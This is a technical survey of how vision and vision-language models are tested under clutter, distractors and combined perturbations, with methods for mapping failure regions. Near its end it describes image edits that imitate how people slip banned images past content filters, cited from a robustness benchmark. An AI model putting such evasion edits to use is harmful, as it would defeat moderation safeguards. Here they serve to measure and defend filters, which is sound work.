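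*Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks* (Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi, 2019) summarises five decades of research, which found that flankers interfere from farther away as the target's eccentricity (its distance from the point the person is looking at) increases. According to a rule of thumb called Bouma's law, flankers do not interfere if their distance from the target is more than half its eccentricity. For a letter 10 degrees to the side, this limit is 5 degrees.

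Crowding depends little on the size of the letters but strongly on how similar the flankers are to the target. Black letters strongly crowd another black letter, while white letters or black discs affect it much less. Flankers also interfere more when they lie on the line through the target and the point of gaze.

### Flankers and convolutional networks

Convolutional networks have no point of gaze, but they may still be prone to crowding because many of them use pooling, which merges neighbouring responses, often by keeping only the strongest. If a flanker produces the strongest response in an area, the network discards the response to the target.

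Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten even digits and then added odd digits as flankers. Networks trained only on single digits did worse with two flankers than with one, and worse when the flankers were closer to the target. Letters in printed fonts did more harm than odd digits, even though they look less like the targets. Volokitin and colleagues attribute this to the letters' edges and brightness, since about 40 percent of the letters' pixels were white, compared with 20 percent for the digits. The comparison therefore changed the strength of the flankers as well as their similarity to the target.

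Some networks also trained with a flanker 120 pixels away on each side of the digit. They did better with flankers at that distance than on single digits, but worse with flankers 240 pixels away. Contrary to the paper's abstract, training with flankers helped, but only at the spacing used in training.

Volokitin and colleagues also tested a design loosely based on the human retina, which takes sharp crops from the middle of the image and coarser crops of larger areas. It could recognise a digit near the centre despite flankers. But the comparison with ordinary networks also reflects differences in resolution. Those networks saw the whole 1,920-pixel image shrunk to 60 pixels, so a 120-pixel digit was less than 4 pixels wide and flankers 120 pixels away practically touched it.

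Lonnqvist and colleagues tested larger networks (a variant of AlexNet, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121) with a method closer to experiments on people. Each network learned eight letters, always shown alone, 56 pixels left of the centre of a 224-pixel image. The researchers reduced the detail towards the edges to imitate peripheral vision. They then added flanking letters 25 to 45 pixels from the target in all directions, and varied the size and colour of the letters. Pairs of flankers alone gave 70,400 combinations.

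The networks recognised nearly all the letters without flankers and did worse when flankers were present, especially at close range. In other respects the pattern differed from human crowding. Matching colours had no clear effect, and pairs of flankers reduced accuracy most when placed along the diagonal from top left to bottom right. In some cases, accuracy was poor with distant flankers and better with near ones. This happened mainly with the letters S and H, which the networks had not learned, but some odd results remained when those letters were excluded. Lonnqvist and colleagues concluded that only averaging over several training runs could reduce such irregularities, so a test that varies the images shown to a single trained network may partly measure chance effects of its training.

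They also report that distance affected the networks less than it affects people. They compared the networks with published findings instead of testing people on the same images, and their choice of distances makes this result hard to judge. By Bouma's law, flankers would affect a person looking at the centre of these images only within about 28 pixels, and nine of the eleven distances were greater than that.

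Photographs allow a more realistic test. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos pasted an object from one photograph into another and ran object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object they find. Moving the pasted object slightly could change its label or make the detector miss it. It could also change the detector's output for objects elsewhere in the picture, so clutter can matter even when it isn't beside the target. However, a pasted object has unnatural edges and often doesn't belong in the scene, either of which could contribute to the errors.

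### Distractors that suggest an answer

A VLM has to work out which part of an image a question is about, so a distractor's meaning can matter as well as its position. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, using four open 7-to-9-billion-parameter models that reason at length before answering.

In one task, an image generator added one to four distractors to a photograph, and the model had to name the category of the photograph's main object. Aligned distractors, such as a birdcage in a photograph of a bird, suggested the right answer. Conflicting distractors, such as a birdcage in a photograph of a vehicle, suggested a wrong one. Irrelevant distractors, such as a television, suggested neither.

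Accuracy fell as the number of distractors rose. Conflicting distractors did the most harm, while aligned ones did little or none. The same generator added both kinds, so its editing alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The results for aligned distractors don't prove that extra objects are harmless, because the hint these distractors give may offset the harm they do. Irrelevant distractors are a fairer test of whether extra objects do harm.

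The other task used mathematical problems with diagrams. A program placed other figures around each diagram without overlapping it, which rules out occlusion. Here the first distractor did much more harm than each additional one, and irrelevant tables did more than geometric figures.

In both tasks, the models became less accurate, but their reasoning didn't get much longer. Irrelevant sentences in the question, by contrast, led to longer reasoning and more errors. A tester therefore can't rely on unusually long reasoning to detect that something in the image has distracted a model.

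*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Its benchmark, Distract-Bench, has 506 questions about charts, mathematics, everyday scenes and other subjects. Each image contains an added detail that is true but irrelevant to the question. Experts designed 100 examples, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote further editing instructions based on them. An image generator followed these instructions, and human reviewers removed any image where the added detail affected the correct answer.

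The table shows six of the ten models. OpenVLThinker is a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last two columns give the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that mentioned the distractor.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Right answers mentioning it (%) | Wrong answers mentioning it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 6.3 | 14 | 34 |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2 | 12.8 | 22 | 37 |
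| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8 | 1.2 | 35 | 51 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0 | 4.0 | 32 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 7.5 | 14 | 44 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 3.6 | 9 | 53 |

All six reasoning models built from Qwen models lost more accuracy than the originals when distractors were added. When Sun and colleagues applied ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur to the same 506 images, the reasoning models held up slightly better on average than the originals, so their weakness seems specific to distractors. But five of the six comparisons use the same original, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so a lucky result for that model would widen all five gaps. In the sixth, the Qwen3-VL pair, the drops differ by only about 14 questions, which could be chance.

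Sun and colleagues argue that distractors often enter a model's reasoning and lead it to a wrong answer. Models' mentions of distractors fit this explanation but don't prove it. Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned the distractor in 35 percent of its right answers and lost almost no accuracy, so a mention can be harmless. A difficult question might also cause a model both to describe everything in the image, including the distractor, and to answer wrongly.

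The drop includes any harm done by redrawing the image. A generator that adds a label to a chart may also slightly move a line or blur a number, and a reviewer could miss this. A tester could measure this harm by having the generator redraw each image without adding anything.

### More objects of the same size

Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing images with a program. In one test, they placed 40-pixel symbols on a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel canvas and raised the number of targets from 2 to 96, adding an equal number of look-alike symbols to each image. The symbols always spanned the same number of tokens, so shrinking symbols can't explain a loss of recall.

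| Model | Recall with 2 targets (%) | Recall with 96 targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 57 |
| Gemma 4 | 100 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100 | 22 |

Most models clearly did worse with more objects, but adding objects changed several things at once. With 96 targets, a model has to write a longer answer, reject more look-alikes and distinguish objects that are closer together. Models stopped listing targets too early, placed points less accurately and reported look-alikes as targets.

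Some other experiments narrow down the cause. Shi and colleagues drew up to 640 thin grey lines per megapixel behind the symbols. This had no clear effect on any model's recall, so extra ink alone is not enough to cause the problem. They also kept 16 targets at the same size while enlarging the canvas from about 1 to 8.4 megapixels. GPT-5.6 accepted the largest canvas without resizing it, yet its recall fell from 100 to 91 percent. Since the number of targets didn't change, this loss more likely comes from the larger search area.

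In architectural drawings, the surroundings did more harm. Packing eight sections of a drawing into one image, without reducing the number of tokens per symbol, lowered GPT-5.6's recall from 77 to 47 percent. Half of the packed images contained no more than four targets, so long answers are unlikely to be the main reason. The packed images had more area, more linework and more non-target symbols, and this test can't separate their effects.

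Another test used floor plans and scored only the targets in one block, which stayed the same throughout. When the image also included eight neighbouring blocks, GPT-5.6's F1 score for the first block fell by 0.22. The added blocks also reduced the number of tokens per symbol, but the score fell by 0.23 in the 39 plans where symbols still spanned more than one token. However, the model also had to report the targets in the added blocks.

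The newest models can handle far more objects. In a separate test at 1.5 tokens per side, GPT-6.1 found nearly all targets in images with up to 324 targets. GPT-5.6's recall dropped from 91 percent with 128 targets to 29 percent with 324. Six of its 12 answers with 324 targets contained no positions, so it found about 58 percent of the targets in the other six images. Claude Opus 5.5 had a recall of 83 percent with 196 targets because it found every target in ten images and returned an empty list for two. Its failures were occasional empty answers, but a tester who looked only at the average might expect it to miss a few symbols in each image.

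### Replacing distractors with black images

Adding clutter as extra images gives the model both irrelevant content and a longer input. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used a control that separates the two. They took 9,052 multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, each answerable from a single image, and added up to five distractor images. The distractors were separate images, so they neither hid nor shrank the target. The researchers screened most of them to make sure none could support an answer to the question.

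The tests used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision) and repeated each question with the answer options in different positions. On average, accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one distractor and 13.3 points with five.

For the control, they replaced every distractor with a black image of the same dimensions. The model then received the same number of visual tokens in the same positions, but without the distractors' content. Five black images lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. If $D_{\text{real}}$ is the drop with real distractors and $D_{\text{black}}$ the drop with black ones, the share of the loss due to content is

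$$\frac{D_{\text{real}} - D_{\text{black}}}{D_{\text{real}}} = \frac{13.3 - 3.2}{13.3} \approx 76\%$$

The remaining 24 percent of the loss occurs even when the additional images are empty. The split is the same with one distractor, where the drops are 3.7 and 0.9 points.

The average of 76 percent conceals large differences between benchmarks, as these examples with five distractors show.

| Model and benchmark | Drop, real images (points) | Drop, black images (points) | Share due to content (%) |
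|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, sizes of objects (CLEVR) | 20.0 | 1.7 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, counting (MIMIC) | 5.2 | 4.0 | 24 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, sizes of objects (CLEVR) | 7.3 | −1.4 | 119 |

On the counting questions, most of Qwen2.5-VL's loss in accuracy came from the longer input. For LLaVA-OneVision, the share of the loss due to the content of the added images exceeds 100 percent because the model was slightly more accurate with black images added than with no images added.

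The result also depends on the order of averaging. For Qwen2.5-VL, averaging the five benchmarks' shares gives 72 percent, while averaging the drops first and then computing the share gives about 81 percent. Averaging the drops first is more stable, because averaging the shares weights all benchmarks equally, and a one-point change moves a benchmark's share much further when its drop is small.

The calculation assumes that a longer input does the same harm whether the extra images are black or full of objects. It also uses "content" broadly, to cover two effects. Replacing the distractors with black images removes competing details, and it also makes the right image easier to find, because a model can easily tell that a black image is irrelevant.

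### Finding the right image

To separate those two difficulties, Huynh and colleagues first asked the models which image was relevant to the question. With five distractors, guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-VL chose correctly 82 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark. LLaVA-OneVision did so 26 to 34 percent of the time and tended to choose the second image regardless of where the relevant one was. Poor selection could explain much of LLaVA-OneVision's drop in performance, but probably not Qwen2.5-VL's.

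They then told the models which image was relevant, but left the others in place. These are Qwen2.5-VL's results:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, no distractors (%) | Accuracy, five distractors (%) | Accuracy, five distractors, right image named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 87.7 | 67.7 | 79.3 |
| What'sUp | 97.1 | 74.1 | 85.5 |
| CV-Bench | 78.3 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| MIMIC | 74.6 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| BLINK | 64.8 | 58.8 | 54.5 |
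| Average | 80.5 | 67.4 | 69.7 |

On average, naming the image recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points lost. Huynh and colleagues conclude that distractors still interfere after a model has identified the right image. However, the effect varied by benchmark. Naming the image recovered about half or more of the loss on CLEVR and What'sUp, but it lowered accuracy on the other three.

The wording of the prompt may have caused some of that harm. The prompt that named the image also gave stricter instructions on how to answer, and with only one distractor its average accuracy was 74.2 percent, compared with 76.8 for the ordinary prompt. Going from one distractor to five lowered accuracy by 4.5 points when the prompt named the image and by 9.4 points when it did not. Naming the image may therefore help by more than the 2.3-point gain seen with five distractors. Testing the naming prompt on the relevant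 image alone would show how much the wording lowers accuracy.

Huynh and colleagues found better evidence for interference by changing the model's processing instead of the prompt. In nine of Qwen2.5-VL's 28 layers, they blocked the attention that carries information from the distractor images to the text that follows them. This corrected 47 percent of the answers that five distractors had made wrong, and introduced errors in only 5 percent of those that had stayed right. Blocking attention between images in the same layers instead corrected 10 percent and introduced errors in 57 percent. Much of the harm seems to occur when details from irrelevant images affect how the model represents the question.

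Training can reduce this harm. Huynh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on other questions with distractor images. They counted an answer as right only if it was right for every arrangement of the options. With five distractors, the model's accuracy rose from 51.4 to 64.1 percent, and to 67.0 percent when the training also penalised answers that changed because of distractors. Accuracy without distractors rose by only 1.3 and 4.1 points, so most of the gain came from handling distractors better. Unlike the gains from training with flankers at a fixed spacing, these carried over to benchmarks the model hadn't trained on. But the distractors were whole images, so the gains may not extend to objects within a scene.

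### Which effects the tests separate

The experiments on VLMs keep different things fixed, so their drops measure different effects of clutter.

| Test | What it isolates | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Bae and colleagues, photographs | effect of a distractor's meaning | harm from extra objects and from editing |
| Sun and colleagues | little beyond the combined effect | the distractor and the redrawing of the image |
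| Shi and colleagues, 2 to 96 targets | effect of more objects at a fixed size | length of answer, look-alikes and spacing |
| Shi and colleagues, packed drawings | effect of more surroundings at a fixed symbol size | area, linework and other symbols |
| Huynh and colleagues, black images | effect of content at a fixed input length | choosing the right image and interference from the others |

To separate more of these effects in the dog test, a tester could add a cat to the lawn beside the dog and make two control versions of each photograph, with a bucket or a plain grey shape in the cat's place. All three additions cover the same area of lawn, so the dog stays equally large and visible and the model receives the same number of tokens.

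Suppose the cat lowers accuracy by 15 points, the bucket by 5 and the grey shape by 4. Most of the loss from the cat then comes from something specific to it, which could be its resemblance to a dog or that "cat" is a possible answer. A sign with the word "cat" on it would help distinguish these two explanations, because it shows the same wrong answer without looking like an animal. Moving the cat to the far side of the lawn would show whether its distance from the dog matters.

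## Mapping failure when several conditions change together

A model can handle small objects and partly covered objects but still fail on objects that are both. This invented table shows a model's accuracy, in percent, as a tester varies the width of a dog in the image and the share of the dog that a grey square covers. Bold marks accuracies below the required 80 percent.

| Width of the dog | 0% covered | 20% covered | 40% covered | 60% covered |
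|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 pixels | 95 | 94 | 92 | 88 |
| 100 pixels | 94 | 92 | 87 | **74** |
| 50 pixels | 92 | 87 | **72** | **51** |
| 25 pixels | 87 | **73** | **50** | **31** |

A sweep over coverage with the largest dog gives only the top row, where accuracy is at least 88 percent. A sweep over size with an uncovered dog gives only the first column, where accuracy is at least 87 percent. The model meets its requirement at every step of both sweeps but misses it in six of the nine combinations that neither sweep includes. These six cells form a failure region, a connected set of conditions in which the model misses its requirement.

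A model might behave like this because covering part of a small dog leaves so few pixels visible. If the dog fills a square, covering 60 percent of it leaves 16,000 pixels visible when the dog is 200 pixels wide, but only 250 when it is 25 pixels wide.

Altering two properties together turns the boundary condition from a single severity into a line through the table. This model is reliable up to 60 percent coverage when the dog is 200 pixels wide, 40 percent at 100 pixels and 20 percent at 50. At 25 pixels, it fails at every tested coverage above zero. The statement "reliable up to 60 percent coverage" is therefore true only for the largest dogs.

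### When two alterations interact

Two alterations interact if the effect of one depends on the setting of the other. A simple measure compares the drop from both together with the sum of the separate drops:

$$I = D_{AB} - (D_A + D_B)$$

In the table, 60 percent coverage alone causes a 7-point drop, and shrinking the dog to 25 pixels alone causes an 8-point drop. Together they cause a 64-point drop, so the interaction is 64 − (7 + 8) = 49 points.

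A failure region can also exist when the alterations don't interact. If two alterations each lower accuracy by 10 points and their effects add up, a model with a clean accuracy of 95 percent scores 85 percent with either one and 75 percent with both. If the pass threshold lies between those two scores, the model fails only when both alterations are applied.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured interactions between changed conditions in *LIBERO-Plus*, a test of vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. One such model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1 percent of unaltered tasks with a simulated robot arm. Its success rate was 92.4 percent with new background textures, 59.7 percent with a moved camera and 37.2 percent when the arm started in a different position.

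Fei and colleagues then tested this model on all 15 pairs of six kinds of alteration, with 2,000 trials per condition. The table shows four of them. The separate rates differ slightly from those above because they come from this experiment. Both "expected" columns start from the 97.1 percent success rate on unaltered tasks. One subtracts the drop from each alteration, and the other multiplies by the share of successes that survives each alteration.

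| Pair | Each alone (%) | Expected, adding drops (%) | Expected, multiplying shares (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 85.8 and 57.3 | 46.0 | 50.6 | 37.7 |
| Background and image noise | 85.8 and 71.5 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| Image noise and arm position | 71.5 and 39.1 | 13.5 | 28.8 | 22.2 |
| Camera and arm position | 57.3 and 39.1 | below 0 | 23.1 | 19.1 |

Fei and colleagues use the multiplying rule, by which the model did worse than expected on all 15 pairs. They conclude that robustness to combined alterations can't be broken down into robustness to each one. But by the adding rule, the model did worse than expected on only seven pairs. The separate drops from changing the camera and the arm's starting position add up to more than 97.1 points, so the combination could hardly be worse than the sum. The clearest interaction in the experiment is between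 the background and the camera, where the model did worse than expected by both rules. Twelve of the 15 pairs were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and five remain so after correction for running 15 tests.

Each alteration in this experiment is either on or off, so the results can show how alterations interact but not how severe they must be before a model fails. The benchmark's five difficulty levels don't supply this information, because they are based on how many of four reference models completed a task rather than on how severe the alteration was.

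For a robot, it can also matter when the image is altered. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports that corrupting the camera image did relatively little harm while the arm was grasping an object. It did more harm while the arm was reaching, carrying the object or about to put it down, though how much more depended strongly on the model.

### Testing every combination

The simplest way to map a failure region is with a full grid. The tester chooses levels for each property, tests every combination on the same base images, marks each cell as a pass or a failure, and joins neighbouring failures into regions.

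The number of model calls grows quickly as properties are added to the grid. Three properties at ten levels each make 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cells, and testing each cell on 500 images takes 500,000 calls. Sweeping the three properties separately would take only 15,000. Adding a fourth property at ten levels would raise the grid's total to 5 million.

Photographs also make it hard to change one property without disturbing another, a problem that computer-rendered scenes avoid. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2022) built *3DB*, a software framework for testing vision models on rendered scenes. The user supplies three-dimensional models of objects and surroundings, then chooses which properties to vary, such as pose, size, background, light and occlusion. The software renders the combinations, runs the vision model on each image and records its answer with the exact settings.

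One test varied both background and zoom in images of an orange given to ResNet-18. The network was generally highly accurate at double zoom, but failed at that zoom when the orange was in front of a brightly lit mountain landscape. Varying only the zoom against one of the easier backgrounds would have missed this failure.

Each rendered object also needs to be tested before any alteration. On a plain white background and in an easy pose, ResNet-18 recognised the rendered baseball every time but the rendered mug only 13.4 percent of the time. A failure map for that mug would mostly reflect this existing problem. To check the renderings, Leclerc and colleagues rebuilt and photographed ten scenes per object in a real room, five that the network had got right and five that it had got wrong. The network's results on the photographs matched its results on the renderings 85 percent of the time.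 This supports the results for individual scenes, but it doesn't test the boundaries of regions on a failure map.

ResNet-18 is old, but the method is still used. *MAPS* (2026) offers a newer set of rendered scenes built around ImageNet classes. It reports that models with the same accuracy can differ in which scene properties affect them, so two such models may need separate maps. *MAPS* is meant for comparing models under the same conditions and doesn't claim to measure how robust they will be in practice.

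### Testing a selection of combinations

A tester who can't test the full grid can test a well-chosen part of it instead. One method, the covering array, is a list of tests in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) gives an example with four properties at three levels each. The full grid has 81 combinations, but 10 are enough to include every pair.

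This method comes from software testing. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites evidence that combinations of two to four inputs reveal more than 90 percent of software failures. A follow-up, *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), notes that a failure may depend on a combination of more settings than the array covers, so testers usually add other tests, such as random ones.

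Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, checked how much testing only selected combinations of alterations misses by first running every combination. They gave four VLMs 1,500 questions about photographs. They altered the images in five ways, such as blur and noise, and the wording of the questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This makes 40 single alterations and 400 combinations of an altered image with an altered question.

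The two Qwen models answered some questions correctly under every individual alteration, but still got 26 to 29 percent of these wrong under at least one combination. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" with either a slightly blurred photograph or a few misread letters in the question, but answered "Brown" with both. It got that question wrong under only four of the 400 combinations.

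Fewer than 0.6 percent of the combined tests on these questions failed, so a tester who mapped only average accuracy would miss this problem. A user with one particular question could still run into a failure.

Some of the failures are errors in the experiment, and a question with 400 chances to fail counts as affected if even one such error occurs. But about 90 percent of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang repeated the tests, and a manual check supported 80 to 89 percent of the most doubtful ones.

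The full grid made it possible to compare methods of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations. The table shows the share of affected questions that each method would have found with the Qwen models.

| How to choose 25 combinations | Affected questions found (%) |
|---|---|
| Covering arrays for pairs | 53–57 |
| Strongest combinations first | 65–68 |
| Order learned from other models' failures | about 80 |

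The covering arrays probably did worst because they include each pair of alterations, such as blur and misread letters, at only one combination of strengths. They can easily miss a failure that occurs only with a particular blur strength and a particular number of misread letters.

Testing only the strongest combinations also misses failures. Of the questions that passed all 25, 11 to 14 percent failed at some milder setting. This may be partly because stronger text edits can change different letters from weaker ones, so a stronger edit doesn't always include the change that caused the failure.

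Another approach is to test a small, balanced selection of combinations, called a fractional factorial design, and estimate the average effect of each property. Sarkar (2026) proposes this in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, but acknowledges that analysing one property at a time can miss interactions. In the dog table, for example, accuracy for a 25-pixel dog averages about 60 percent, which wrongly suggests that the model can't recognise small dogs even when nothing covers them.

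Averages are more useful for deciding which properties to include in a grid. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) ranked such properties by how difficult they are for robots, and found a consistent order in simulation and on a real robot. However, a property that matters only in combination with another may rank low and be left out.

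### Finding the edge by bisection

Many of a grid's calls test cells far from the edge of a region. Bisection concentrates its calls near the edge by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026) use bisection in *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, a framework for testing visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which builds a map from a camera's video while tracking where the camera is.

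In an example that illustrates the method, fog limits visibility to between 10 and 20 metres. The system fails if the error in its estimated path exceeds 1.5 metres, and the search may stop once the interval is 2 metres wide.

1. The search tests both ends. The error is 2.3 metres at a visibility of 10 metres, a failure, and 0.8 metres at 20, a pass.
2. It tests the midpoint, 15 metres. The error is 1.1 metres, so the edge must be between 10 and 15.
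3. It tests 12 metres. The error is 1.4 metres, another pass, so the edge is between 10 and 12 metres and the search stops.

These numbers only illustrate the method. In the actual experiment, Hefny and colleagues turned a daytime street video into a night scene, added fog and tested the ORB-SLAM3 system at visibilities from 10 to 200 metres. They found the edge between a visibility of 24 metres, where the error was 0.3 metres, and 21 metres, where it was 28.3 metres. An earlier test at fixed settings had only placed the edge between 20 and 50 metres.

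For a range of width $R$ and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the number of tests is

$$n = 2 + \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{R}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here the range was 190 metres wide and the tolerance was 5 metres, so the search took eight tests. Hefny and colleagues estimate that a sweep in small steps would have taken 37.

Bisection assumes that failure is monotone along the axis, which here means that a system that fails at one visibility also fails at every lower one. The reported result fits a search that tested 10, 200, 105, 57, 33, 21, 27 and 24 metres, in that order. If ORB-SLAM3 had also failed between 60 and 70 metres, that search would have missed those failures and reported the same edge.

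A pocket of failures can also make the search return the wrong edge. If the system failed between 100 and 110 metres, the test at 105 would fail and the search would continue above 105. It would then return an edge near 110 metres, although the system still works at 50.

Some results in the same paper aren't monotone. With 80 specks of simulated dirt on the lens, the MASt3R-SLAM system had an average error of 3.1 centimetres, but with 150 specks the average was 2.2 centimetres. If the limit were 2.5 centimetres, the system would fail with 80 specks and pass with 150. Each average covers only three runs, so chance may explain the difference. Testing a few evenly spaced settings before starting the search can reveal wide pockets of failure but may miss narrow ones.

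Bisection also searches along only one line through the space of conditions. The search above varied the fog and left the night effect unchanged, so it found one point on the edge of a region. To trace the whole edge, a tester has to repeat the search for every combination of the other properties. With three properties at ten levels each, that takes 100 searches of up to six tests, or at most 600 cells instead of 1,000. The reduction would be much larger if the searched property had 100 levels, with at most 900 cells tested instead of 10,000.

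The effect of combining conditions varied in these experiments. At the strongest settings, rain increased the error of a system called S3PO-GS by 23 percent and dirt on the lens by 33 percent, but together they increased it by 243 percent. For ORB-SLAM3, a cracked lens with dirt on it was hardly worse than a cracked lens alone. Hefny and colleagues don't report results for night or fog alone, so it isn't clear how much of the failure at 21 metres comes from the combination.

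### Searching for failures and expanding them

When many properties vary, even a coarse grid has too many points to test. *PoseExaminer* (Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2023) tests models that estimate a person's body position from an image. It describes a pose by 63 angles, three for each of 21 joints. Testing only two values of each angle would take 2⁶³ poses, or about nine billion billion.

The method first looks for many separate failures by starting 320 searches from different random poses. Each search proposes poses, renders a person in them, runs the model and moves towards poses that produce larger errors. The method also favours searches that are far apart, so that they don't all find the same failure. A pose counts as a failure if the model misplaces the joints by more than 90 millimetres on average.

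The second phase expands each failure to find its limits. The program takes one joint at a time and samples poses slightly beyond the current range of that joint's angles. If all of these poses are physically possible and the model fails on every one, the program widens the range. The result is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each of the 63 angles.

For PARE, the most robust of the four models tested, 75.3 percent of the searches found a failure. The boxes averaged 3.9 radians from corner to corner, equivalent to a range of just under 30 degrees for each of the 63 angles if spread evenly. When the searches could also place a small object in front of the person, 94.5 percent found a failure and the average range grew to about 40 degrees. Pose and occlusion together therefore cause more failures than pose alone, at least when a search picks a bad place for the object.

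The searches are designed to find failures, so the 75.3 percent is not the share of poses on which PARE fails. The next section discusses whether this makes such a test adversarial.

Liu and colleagues checked the boxes by sampling new poses from inside them. PARE's error was below the limit on only 1.3 percent of these, so the boxes contain almost only failures. This check can't detect failures outside the boxes, and a box fits a failure region with a slanted edge badly. In the dog table, a box that starts from the worst cell can grow to include widths of 25 and 50 pixels at 40 and 60 percent coverage. It can't grow further without including a cell that passes, so it leaves out two of the six failing cells.

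### When to trust a reported region

A cell tested on too few images can appear to fail by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 85 percent in all 1,000 cells of a grid and the requirement is 80 percent. With 50 new images in each cell, about 120 cells will appear to fail. With 500, about one will.

Testers usually reuse the same base images in every cell of the grid so they can pair the results. But if those images are unusually difficult, accuracy will be too low across the whole grid, and neighbouring cells may fail together and look like a real region of failure.

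The edge of a region is less certain than its middle. A tester can show this by marking a cell as a failure only if its whole 95 percent confidence interval is below the requirement, and as a pass only if the whole interval is above it. The tester marks all other cells undecided. With 500 images per cell, all 16 cells in the dog table would be clear passes or failures. With 50 per cell, only three of the six failures would be clear, and seven cells would be undecided. The tester can then run more images in those seven cells.

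A tester needs new images to confirm the region, because the cells that looked worst will partly be those that happened to get harder images. Sarkar uses separate images to diagnose a model and to measure its final accuracy, and Wan and Wang tested their learned order on photographs they had not used to learn it. The tester should run the new images at settings inside the failure region, just outside it and at random elsewhere. The random settings can reveal isolated pockets of failure. If 300 of them all pass, up to about 1 percent of the remaining conditions could still fail, at 95 percent confidence.

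A region is also more useful if people can act on its description. As with a single boundary, real settings are better for this than severity labels. For example, if a model is known to fail when visibility is below about 24 metres, a vehicle using it can slow down or stop in those conditions. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) similarly builds its conditions from properties that are meaningful to people. A box of 63 joint angles is precise but hard to use. Another PoseExaminer result, that PARE does worse on very thin and very heavy people, is much easier to act on.

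A simple rule may have to exclude some conditions in which the model works. For the dog table, a safe rule would be to use the model only if the dog is at least 100 pixels wide and at most 40 percent covered. This excludes all six failing cells, but also four of the ten that pass. The user also has to be able to check whether an image meets the rule. Measuring a dog's width in the image is easy, but estimating how much of it is covered may require a second model, whose errors the tester would also have to measure.

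## How perturbation tests differ from adversarial tests

Perturbation tests measure how often a model fails under stated conditions, while adversarial tests search for an alteration that makes it fail. A camera on a foggy road gets whatever fog there happens to be, so the tester needs to know how often fog makes the model fail. But a person who wants to post a banned image can keep editing it until a website's filter accepts it, so the filter's tester needs to know whether any edit gets through.

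### The two definitions

Let $f$ be a model, $x$ an image and $y$ the right answer. For the average case, the tester states a distribution $C$ of alterations, such as fog that is as thick, and thick as often, as on real roads. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the expected accuracy over that distribution:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\big]$$

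For the worst case, the tester states a budget $B$, the set of all permitted alterations. It might contain every image in which no pixel value has changed by more than 3 percent of its range. Adversarial robustness is the share of images that the model gets right under every alteration in the budget:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = P_{(x,y)}\big(f(b(x)) = y \ \text{ for every } b \in B\big)$$

In an adversarial test, a model fails on an image if even one alteration causes an error, and that alteration can differ for each image and model. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) expresses the same idea as a distance, counting the images that are farther than $\varepsilon$ from the nearest image the model gets wrong.

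Hendrycks and Dietterich write the worst case in a looser form:

$$R_{\text{shared}} = \min_{b \in B} P_{(x,y)}\big(f(b(x)) = y\big)$$

Here the minimum is outside the probability, so the same alteration is applied to every image. If $C$ contains only alterations from $B$, then $R_{\text{worst}} \le R_{\text{shared}} \le R_{\text{avg}}$.

All three can be calculated from the benchmark in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023), which imitates the edits people use to get banned images past filters. The main score uses three of these edits: a coloured pattern over the picture, a layer of low-contrast triangles, and a tilted copy of the picture combined with another photograph. The model has to choose among 16 categories.

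| Model | Average over the three edits (%) | Hardest single edit (%) | Right under all three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B8 | 82.5 | 71.5 | 61.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L14 | 76.5 | 70.6 | 55.5 |
| Inception-ResNet | 41.3 | 22.6 | 8.4 |

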